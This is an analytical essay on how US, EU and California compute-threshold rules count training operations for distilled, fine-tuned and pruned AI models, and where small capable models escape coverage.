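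The proposal counted multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third as two operations, as the 6 × N × D formula does. Chips often do both in one step, so a developer could otherwise have halved its total by counting them as one. The proposal defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, so fine-tuning counted too.

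The text does not mention synthetic data. Under the definition, a student's training on a teacher's answers would count, since the student is learning from data. The operations used to generate those answers probably wouldn't, because the teacher learns nothing from generating them and the student hasn't started training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts as part of its own learning, so those operations probably would count. The total for DeepSeek's R1 would then include its practice attempts, while the totals for the R1 students would exclude the operations used to generate their 800,000 examples. If the teacher instead supplies probabilities while the student trains, a regulator could argue that both models' operations belong to one process. Even then, the hypothetical student's total would stay well below 10^26.

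The proposal also applied the cutoff to the "training run" instead of the model. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and then 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the cutoff, but each stage is below it, and the proposal did not specify whether the stages count as one run or two. The wording does, however, benefit a person who modifies a large open-weight model, because they conduct only a small run and have nothing to report.

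Commerce's proposal kept the order's 10^26 cutoff but said a separate survey would cover biological models, so it did not clarify "primarily". The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said the minimum was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as the technology advanced, but said that updating the conditions might limit how many. That implies raising the cutoff over time. The department did not discuss lowering it, which would be necessary to cover efficient small models.

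### The export rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took a different approach to the compute count in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule. The rule restricted exports of advanced chips and of the parameters of the most powerful closed models. It required a licence to send those parameters to any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations, and exempted open-weight models. The bureau warned that models trained on biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons, but Perkins Coie, a law firm, gives the baseline for the new control as 10^26 operations, which no known biological model had come close to.

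This rule's more detailed definition of operations covered pre-training and later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating the training data, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). It is unclear from the definition whether generating text with another model counts as collecting data. A developer would surely have argued that it does, and the exclusion makes that easier to argue. The counterargument is that a model creates synthetic text through calculation, while collection means gathering what already exists. None of the three texts expressly counted synthetic data, and the two that defined training are both easier to read as excluding it.

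The export rule was clearer about models built on other models. According to Perkins Coie, a closed model based on an open-weight one needed a licence if the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total. The smaller R1 students took around 10^20 to 10^21 operations of extra training, so a closed version of one would have fallen far below this threshold. Even DeepSeek-V3's entire training took less than a seventh of 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

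*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, extended the control on models produced abroad with controlled American chips to fine-tuned and quantized versions. Quantizing a model means storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it takes up less memory. A quantized copy of a controlled model would have remained controlled even though making it took hardly any compute. A distilled student probably would not have, because it has its own parameters and its own training might take only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations.

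The rule also put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A foreign company could have sent questions to a controlled American model and trained a student model on the answers without any controlled parameters leaving the data centre. Approved operators abroad had to limit how fast information left their systems and secure those systems against "model extraction attacks", but these measures were meant to stop people from copying the parameters. A few billion tokens of good answers may be enough to train a useful student, as the R1 models showed.

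### Revocation

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised its reporting rule. About a month later xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI counts as the first released model above 10^26. By Epoch's estimates, no model released while the order was in force crossed the general cutoff. But companies also had to report models still in training, and Grok-3 was very probably in training before the revocation. Of the two cutoffs, known models had already passed only the biological one.

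The export rule formally lasted a few months longer. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The bureau promised a replacement. As late as August 2026, the government's online code of regulations still included one of the rule's licence exceptions (eCFR, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*). Lawmakers in California and New York later reused the 10^26 figure in their laws, without the lower cutoff for biological models.

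## The EU AI Act: a presumption at 10^25 operations

The American order required companies to report a model based on how much compute its training took, whereas the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats compute as evidence of capability. The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models about as capable as the best in existence, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add a model trained with less compute. The Act can therefore cover a small distilled model, but in practice the Commission has to find out about the model and show how capable it is.

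### The capability test

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model can become a systemic-risk model in two ways. Point (a) covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have equivalent capabilities or impact. Compute appears only in Article 51(2), under which a model trained with more than 10^25 operations "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities".

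The Act defines models with systemic risk relative to the best models of the day. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes the class as the most advanced models "at that point in time" and others with an equivalent impact. A model that was among the best in 2024 may no longer qualify in 2026, even though it can help with a cyberattack just as well as before. This matters for efficient small models because they tend to reach a given level of capability after the largest models do, when the standard has already risen.

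*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also pose a systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to such capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

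The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under these guidelines, a model enters the systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. The duty to notify the Commission is narrower. Unless the Commission adopts further criteria, a developer has to notify it only when a model exceeds 10^25 operations or is a large modification of a systemic-risk model. The developer of a very capable small model could therefore have systemic-risk duties without having to notify the Commission. It could also honestly believe that it had no such duties, since the Commission has not yet specified how to test for "most advanced" capabilities.

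### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

Under Article 52(1), a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the compute threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, so a developer can submit the notice before the model exists. In the notice, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

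The rules allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, so a model can exceed the threshold even if its reported estimate falls below it. If DeepSeek reported 9.4 × 10^24 operations for V4-Pro, the minimum that its published figures imply, the true total could be as high as 1.2 × 10^25 and the estimate would still comply.

Along with the notice, a developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the developer, which should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the cutoff. Safeguards don't help the developer's case, because the Commission believes a capable model with good safeguards still has risks that need managing. The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments and end only if it accepts them. If the facts later change substantially, the developer must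 notify the Commission again.

Developers of models just above 10^25 operations should find it easier to rebut the presumption as the largest training runs grow. Kimi K3, at perhaps 2 × 10^25, used less than a twentieth of the compute estimated for Grok-3 a year earlier. Moonshot AI could cite that figure to argue that K3 is not among the most advanced models, though good test scores would undermine the argument. The option to rebut partly addresses the complaint that a fixed cutoff will eventually cover hundreds of ordinary models, but each developer would still have to prepare a case, and the Commission would have to judge it.

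The Commission can also change the cutoff under Article 51(3) through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states in the Council can block. The purpose is to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art as algorithms and hardware improve. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the cutoff, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because it lets the leading developers train larger models and the legal test compares every model with the leading ones.

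Article 51(3) also allows the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators. A model's test score could then trigger a duty to notify, as its training compute does now.

### Designating a model below the cutoff

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

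- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, for which cost, time or energy use can stand in
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
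- the number of registered end users.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out that only one of these criteria directly concerns compute. But parameters and data together largely determine compute, so a small distilled model will usually look unimportant on the first three criteria. Designating it would have to rest on its test results or its users. The number of registered users is a poor measure of how widely an open-weight model is used, because people can download and run it without registering with the developer.

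The mention of biological sequences could partly serve the same purpose as the lower cutoff in the American order. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, the protein model trained with about 10^24 operations. It argues that the wording of Annex XIII suggests lawmakers had biological risks in mind.

Only general-purpose models can be in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission's working criterion for those is the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not meet that criterion. To put it in the class, the Commission would have to find that it is general enough to count as an exception, and then that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Equivalence between a protein model and a chatbot is hard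 to define. A specialised model could be dangerous in its own field and still meet neither condition.

### What each class of model requires

| Class | Main duties |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model under a free and open-source licence | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| Other general-purpose model | The same, plus technical documentation for the AI Office on request, information for companies that build on the model, and a representative in the EU if the developer is based elsewhere |
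| Systemic-risk model, open or closed | All of the above, plus notification, evaluation of the model, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. A licence that forbids commercial use or requires separate permission above a certain number of users does not qualify.

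These duties apply to developers anywhere in the world who make the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, for instance by uploading it to a public repository. The Act can therefore apply to Chinese developers that the Commerce Department's proposal would have missed. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. For newer models, they have had to comply since release.

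### Which operations count

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it exceeds a lower threshold of 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure because the models below 10^23 among its original examples came from non-commercial research groups.

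The 10^23 threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech does not count as a general-purpose model, while an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations could.

For the 10^23 line, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 presumption, it counts the "cumulative" total, which is broader. Recital 111 of the Act, part of the explanatory preamble, includes activities meant to improve the model before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

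| Operations | Counted towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later training of the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training existing parameters that the developer builds on or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
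| Tests, exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |

These rules are much clearer than the American ones, and they follow Erben and colleagues' recommendation for a fixed teacher. They also settle part of the earlier uncertainty about DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek used distillation to merge its specialist models, so the compute spent training those specialists probably doesn't count, but the operations they performed while judging the final model's text probably do.

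### The teacher and student under these rules

The invented student from the first section generates text and its own training is above the 10^23 line, so it is almost certainly a general-purpose model. If a different company owns the teacher, the student's developer must count the compute used to train the student and to generate the teacher's text toward the systemic-risk presumption, but not the compute used to train the teacher. That total is about a quarter of the 10^25 cutoff, so the developer has the basic documentation and copyright duties, or only the copyright policy and training summary if the open-source exemptions apply. The systemic-risk duties don't apply unless the student matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it.

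Small changes in the method can alter this result. Suppose the teacher generated five trillion tokens and the developer kept only the best trillion. The discarded text counts too, so the total rises to 1.05 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. If the developer then published all five trillion tokens, the compute used to generate them would no longer count, and the total would fall to the 4.8 × 10^23 operations used to train the student. The student would be equally capable in both cases. Other developers could also train on the published text without counting the compute used to generate it.

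The guidelines don't expressly mention a student that learns from the teacher's probabilities. Their general rule points towards counting the teacher's operations, since those operations contribute directly to what the student learns. Counting them could put the student over the cutoff. A developer that buys answers from a closed teacher may not know how many parameters the teacher has, and so can only guess how many operations each answer took.

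The outcome may be different when the same company owns both models. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run and to include everything the developer later does with the model. Its guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from the next. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that smaller variants of a general-purpose model remain general-purpose models. By the same logic, a student distilled from a company's own systemic-risk model would be part of that model, and the company would have to assess the student's risks too.

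It is unclear which student models fit the Commission's description. The student in the example trained on ten trillion tokens, mostly ordinary text, which looks like a large pre-training run of its own and therefore the start of a new model. The description fits much better when a company shrinks a finished model and trains the smaller one briefly on the original's answers.

A company might also keep the teacher in-house and release only the student. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A teacher that generates a product's training data could meet that description, but none of the Commission's examples covers it. If the teacher doesn't meet it, only the small student model would be on the market.

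### Modifying someone else's model

Developers often distill a large model into an existing open-weight one, as DeepSeek did with Qwen and Llama, and then count as modifiers of the base model. The Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider. Under the guidelines, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification is an indication of such a change.

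DeepSeek's modification of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 2 × 10^21 operations. That is roughly 0.06% of the 3.5 × 10^24 estimated for the base model, far below the one-third threshold of about 1.2 × 10^24. If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is instead a third of the relevant legal cutoff, or 3.3 × 10^22 for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk one. Even the lower figure is about 16 times what DeepSeek used.

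Yet this small amount of training produced a model that beat GPT-4o on all three tests in DeepSeek's comparison. If the legal question is whether capabilities changed significantly, the compute criterion misclassifies this modification. The Commission could still treat the developer as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative, but a developer relying on the guidelines would reasonably conclude that it had no duties. Alibaba would remain responsible for the base model, and nobody would have to document what the distillation added. The Commission expects few current modifications to meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

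Even if its developer had become a provider, the Qwen-based student still wouldn't have been a systemic-risk model. The base model's training and the generation of private training examples both count towards the cumulative total, but together they come to only about a third of 10^25 operations.

The one-third rule can also leave a gap near 10^25 operations. Suppose someone spends 10^24 operations on further training of an open-weight model that took 9.4 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold for the presumption. But the modifier has added only about 11%, so they do not count as the modified model's provider, and the original developer's model is still below the threshold. On the compute criteria alone, no one has to notify the Commission.

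If someone modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the compute that trained the original, the new version is also presumed to be a systemic-risk model. For the teacher in the example, that would take 10^26 operations. Distilling the teacher into a separate student doesn't modify the teacher, so the teacher's legal status does not pass to another company's student.

### Measuring capability directly

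The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, has published outside experts' proposals for better measures. The European Commission (2025) lists six studies, including one by Erben and colleagues on compute thresholds. Another study proposes using changes in a modified model's behaviour to decide whether it is a new model, which would suit the R1 students much better than the one-third rule.

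The study closest to the legal test is by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They start from the fact that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the combination of scores that captures most of the variation between existing models, and the weights of that combination give a single capability score. In simplified form:

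S = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Each s is a model's score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The suggested tests include MMLU-Pro, a broad set of knowledge and reasoning questions; GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions used in DeepSeek's comparison; difficult competition mathematics; and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model would have high-impact capabilities if S reached a cutoff based on a reference model, which the regulator would choose in light of legal, policy and risk considerations.

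The choice of reference model would decide most cases. On GPQA Diamond, the 32-billion-parameter R1 student scored well above GPT-4o but about 13 points below o1. In early 2025, the student might well have qualified if the reference had been GPT-4o, but probably not if it had been o1. The main attraction of the method is that the student's low compute would have made no difference in either case.

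A combined score would still use general ability as a proxy for danger, because none of the four suggested tests measures a model's ability to help with biological weapons or carry out a cyberattack. Fixed tests also stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the maximum, and developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident. The Commission would therefore have to replace the tests regularly and recalculate the weights and cutoff each time.

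Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose testing models in several areas of ability and combining the results into a measure of generality, which could replace the 10^23 threshold. The Joint Research Centre published their study as outside advice, and it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Another study proposes the number of people who use a model as an indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. That indicator could cover a popular small model, but it would miss one that only a few skilled attackers use.

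### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has also been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, running evaluations, ordering corrective steps and issuing fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

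The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security and independent evaluation. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission can evidently find developers that don't come forward, though it is much easier to notice that a summary is missing than to identify a capable small model.

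Press coverage up to December 2026 seems to contain no reports of a model below 10^25 operations being designated, a developer successfully rebutting the presumption, or a proposal to change the cutoff. The Commission may have made decisions that went unreported, since it keeps much of what developers send it confidential. But Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets, so a designation should eventually become public. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems but left the general-purpose model rules on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

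### Finding and testing a small model

The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has to notify the Commission, but the Commission has to find models below that threshold itself. It can draw on the scientific panel, the complaints tool, the whistleblower tool and the reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, all described in The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The 60-member panel is still new. It held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

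A prominent open-weight model should be easy to find, since researchers test such models within days of release and the AI Office can download and run them. A closed model offered to a few business customers, or a modified version among thousands in a public repository, could go unnoticed for much longer.

Developers' documents would help the Commission choose what to investigate. The technical documentation for an ordinary general-purpose model covers its training and its test results, and the AI Office can ask for it. But developers that qualify for the open-source exemptions don't have to prepare it. DeepSeek publishes most of this information anyway, but another developer could release a model's parameters with little more than instructions for use.

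Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model when the information the provider has supplied is not enough to establish whether the provider complies, or to investigate the risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. Neither ground clearly covers a model that the Commission suspects belongs in that class but has not designated. The Commission could argue that any model with high-impact capabilities is in the class automatically, so testing for them is a check on compliance. A developer might dispute that. If the model is closed, the dispute could delay access to the versions without safeguards, which reveal the most about dangerous capabilities.

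The Commission would then have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even though there is no adopted method for comparing them. After a designation, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and give new reasons for the request.

Timing is another weakness. A developer whose model is above the cutoff has its duties as soon as the model meets the condition, possibly before training has finished, while a designated developer has them only once the Commission informs it of the decision. If the model is open-weight, people may have been downloading it for months by then. The developer can still assess the risks and report incidents, but it can't secure parameters it has already published or recall every copy.

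Designation is therefore most likely to work for a small model that is well known, performs as well as the leading models and remains under its developer's control. For other small models, a delegated act that based the presumption on a test score as well as compute would help more, because developers would have to run the test and notify the Commission themselves. Even then, a relative standard would leave out a student model that matched last year's best models, however dangerous those were.

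## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

The European Commission can designate a model below its compute cutoff, but California's regulators cannot. The state's law covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with fewer is exempt, however well it performs in tests. Lawmakers took this figure from the 2023 executive order and first used it in Senate Bill 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, partly because it left out small models, but a year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which also leaves them out.

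### What SB 1047 would have covered

State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have regulated the developers of "covered models". Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), these were models whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an independent auditor every year. They would also have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

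Supporters defended the cost condition as a protection for small companies. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that most start-ups would have few or no new duties. The commentator thezvi objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that a model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, so the compute needed to reach $100 million would rise as computing became cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, the cutoff would already have been about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and halving the price would have doubled it.

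Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, but not the $100 million cost condition, which would have risen only with inflation. Lowering the compute threshold could not have brought DeepSeek-V3 under the bill, because the model's training cost about $5.6 million.

The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuned models. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The bill classed fine-tuned models below that threshold as "covered model derivatives", along with exact copies, copies with other modifications and copies combined with other software. It required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause critical harm, so a company that released an open-weight model would have had to consider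 what other people might do to it.

SB 1047 was ambiguous about whether cheap fine-tuning would produce a derivative. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. If the cost condition applies to the fine-tuning itself, spending a few hundred dollars to remove a model's refusals would not have produced a derivative. If it only describes the cost of 3 × 10^25 operations, any fine-tuning below that limit would have. The second interpretation is more consistent with the bill, which counted removing safeguards as a post-training modification.

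Neither interpretation covers a new student model trained on a covered model's answers. Fine-tuning meant adjusting a covered model's parameters, and a derivative was a copy of a covered model, whereas a student has its own parameters. The teacher's developer did have to guard against harm that the teacher "materially enabled", and the state's attorney general might have argued that this included harm from the student. But the bill's testing rules mentioned new models only where someone might use a covered model to create another covered model, and a small student would not be covered.

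An early version of the bill paid more attention to capability. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that version defined "hazardous capability" to include dangerous abilities that would appear only after fine-tuning. The definition still applied only to covered models.

### The veto and the state's policy report

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, but applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions.

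Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model. By Epoch AI's estimates, no released model had passed 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have covered any of them. Four months later, DeepSeek's distilled R1 models showed that a small model could beat much larger ones in mathematics and science. They are weaker evidence for his claim about danger, because DeepSeek's comparison did not test for the harms in the bill. They were also fairly general models, unlike the specialised protein models that the 2023 order tried to cover.

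If small models can be just as dangerous, that is a reason to add them to the bill rather than leave the large ones unregulated. Wiener's replies in the press focused on the lack of regulation for large models. Legal Dive reported him saying that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* quotes him calling it a setback for oversight of massive corporations. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argued against Newsom's preference for rules based on how people use a system, because the state cannot enforce limits on use once a developer has built an unsafe model. That argument is strongest for open-weight models, including small ones, since anyone can run them privately.

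After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of researchers to propose principles for a new law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the report proposed thresholds that consider a model's capabilities, downstream impact and level of risk as well as compute. Benchmark scores could indicate capability, and the number of commercial users could indicate impact. The state would update the thresholds as the technology changed.

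A benchmark criterion could cover a capable student model, but only if a high score triggers legal duties even without high compute. If a model has to meet every criterion, each new one narrows the law. SB 53 narrowed its coverage this way by adding a second criterion based on company revenue rather than capability.

### SB 53 and its two groups of developers

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee added a revenue condition of $100 million to the definition of a large developer, which already included a compute condition. By September, according to a later Assembly analysis, the bill's authors had raised that figure to $500 million, dropped independent audits and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. They had also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, so leaving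 out small models was a deliberate concession to the bill's opponents.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations is a frontier model. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

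| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes | |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | |
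| Protect whistleblowers from retaliation and tell employees their rights | Yes | |
| Publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each release | | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using frontier models internally | | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | | Yes |

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

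The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue could train a model using well over 10^26 operations without having to produce a risk framework or face these fines. A company that has never started training a frontier model has no duties under this part of the law, however large its revenue.

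Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that DeepSeek's models were then below the cutoff, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to ignore its safeguards. Weak safeguards make it easier for users to reach whatever dangerous abilities a model has, though they don't make it capable of catastrophic harm.

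### How SB 53 counts operations

Under the law, a model's compute total must include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The rule does not mention distillation, synthetic data or teacher models, so how it applies to them is a matter of interpretation.

Compute used for further training clearly counts toward an existing model's total, so a company that trains a model in stages has to add up the compute from all of them. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal did not settle whether further training counts.

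The rule is less clear when a different company does the later training. Suppose one company releases an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The modified model's total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above the cutoff. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the cutoff, and neither company has used that much itself. Under that wording, the model could be a frontier model with no frontier developer. A regulator could respond that the original compute counts toward the second company's total, because the counting rule includes the original run. The EU's one-third rule leaves a similar gap.

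When a new student model is trained on a teacher's outputs, the teacher's training compute does not appear to count toward the student's total. The student's own training is the "original training run", the teacher is not an earlier version of the student, and distillation does not change the teacher's parameters. If the student begins as an existing open-weight model, the compute used to train that model does count, but DeepSeek's R1 students would still be far below the cutoff.

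A regulator could argue that the teacher's training compute counts too, because the law's list of what the total "shall include" need not be complete, and a model trained on a teacher's answers in some sense depends on that compute. A regulator could also treat generating the training text as computing "for" the student's training run. The second argument is more plausible, since that computation was done specifically to train the student. Counting the teacher's whole training would be a much larger step, and developers would have had little warning of it from such a short rule.

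Pruning is a harder case. A developer prunes a model by removing the parameters that contribute least, then usually trains the remaining ones to recover lost performance. If a company removes half of the example teacher's 10^12 parameters and trains the rest on 10^11 tokens, that training takes about 3 × 10^23 operations. If pruning is a material modification of the teacher, the smaller model's total also includes the teacher's 3 × 10^26, which puts it well above the cutoff. If the pruned model is a new model, its total is about a thousand times smaller.

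It seems more natural to treat a pruned model as a modified version of its teacher than as a new model, because its remaining parameters began as the teacher's. But SB 53 does not define when a modified model becomes a new one, and a developer might prune so heavily and retrain for so long that little of the teacher remained. SB 1047 would have been clearer about a copy that had been pruned but not retrained, because its definition of derivatives included copies modified by means other than fine-tuning.

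Published interpretations do not resolve these cases. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the later operations as modifications "applied to the model", while the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* refers to cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications. Both descriptions are consistent with starting a student model's compute count at zero, but neither addresses distillation. No California court or agency seems to have ruled on the question.

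Researchers have proposed broader ways to count compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including teacher models used for distillation and excluding openly available resources. According to the paper, the European Commission's draft guidelines also counted teachers, though the final version excludes their training. If California adopted the paper's approach, a model distilled from a closed teacher could exceed 10^26 operations, while a similar model distilled from an open-weight teacher would presumably stay below. These are proposals for what lawmakers should count, so they offer little help in interpreting the law California has already enacted.

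### The teacher and student in California

In the running example, the teacher is a frontier model, and the student is far below the cutoff even if its total includes the compute used to generate its training text. That total would pass 10^26 only if the teacher generated about 50 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as in the example. The dispute over counting synthetic data therefore doesn't matter for ordinary distillation in California, but it can determine whether a student passes the EU's lower cutoff.

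An unrelated company that developed the student model has no duties under SB 53 for doing so. Its revenue matters only if it has also trained, or started training, a frontier model.

A large frontier developer that made both the teacher and the student must have a risk framework, but only for its frontier models. It must publish risk summaries if it releases the teacher, but apparently not if it releases only the student. The student might still require a report if it counts as a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The state could argue that it does if the company sells the student as the small version of its flagship. But the developer's own framework sets out how it decides when a modification is substantial, which gives the developer considerable influence over the answer.

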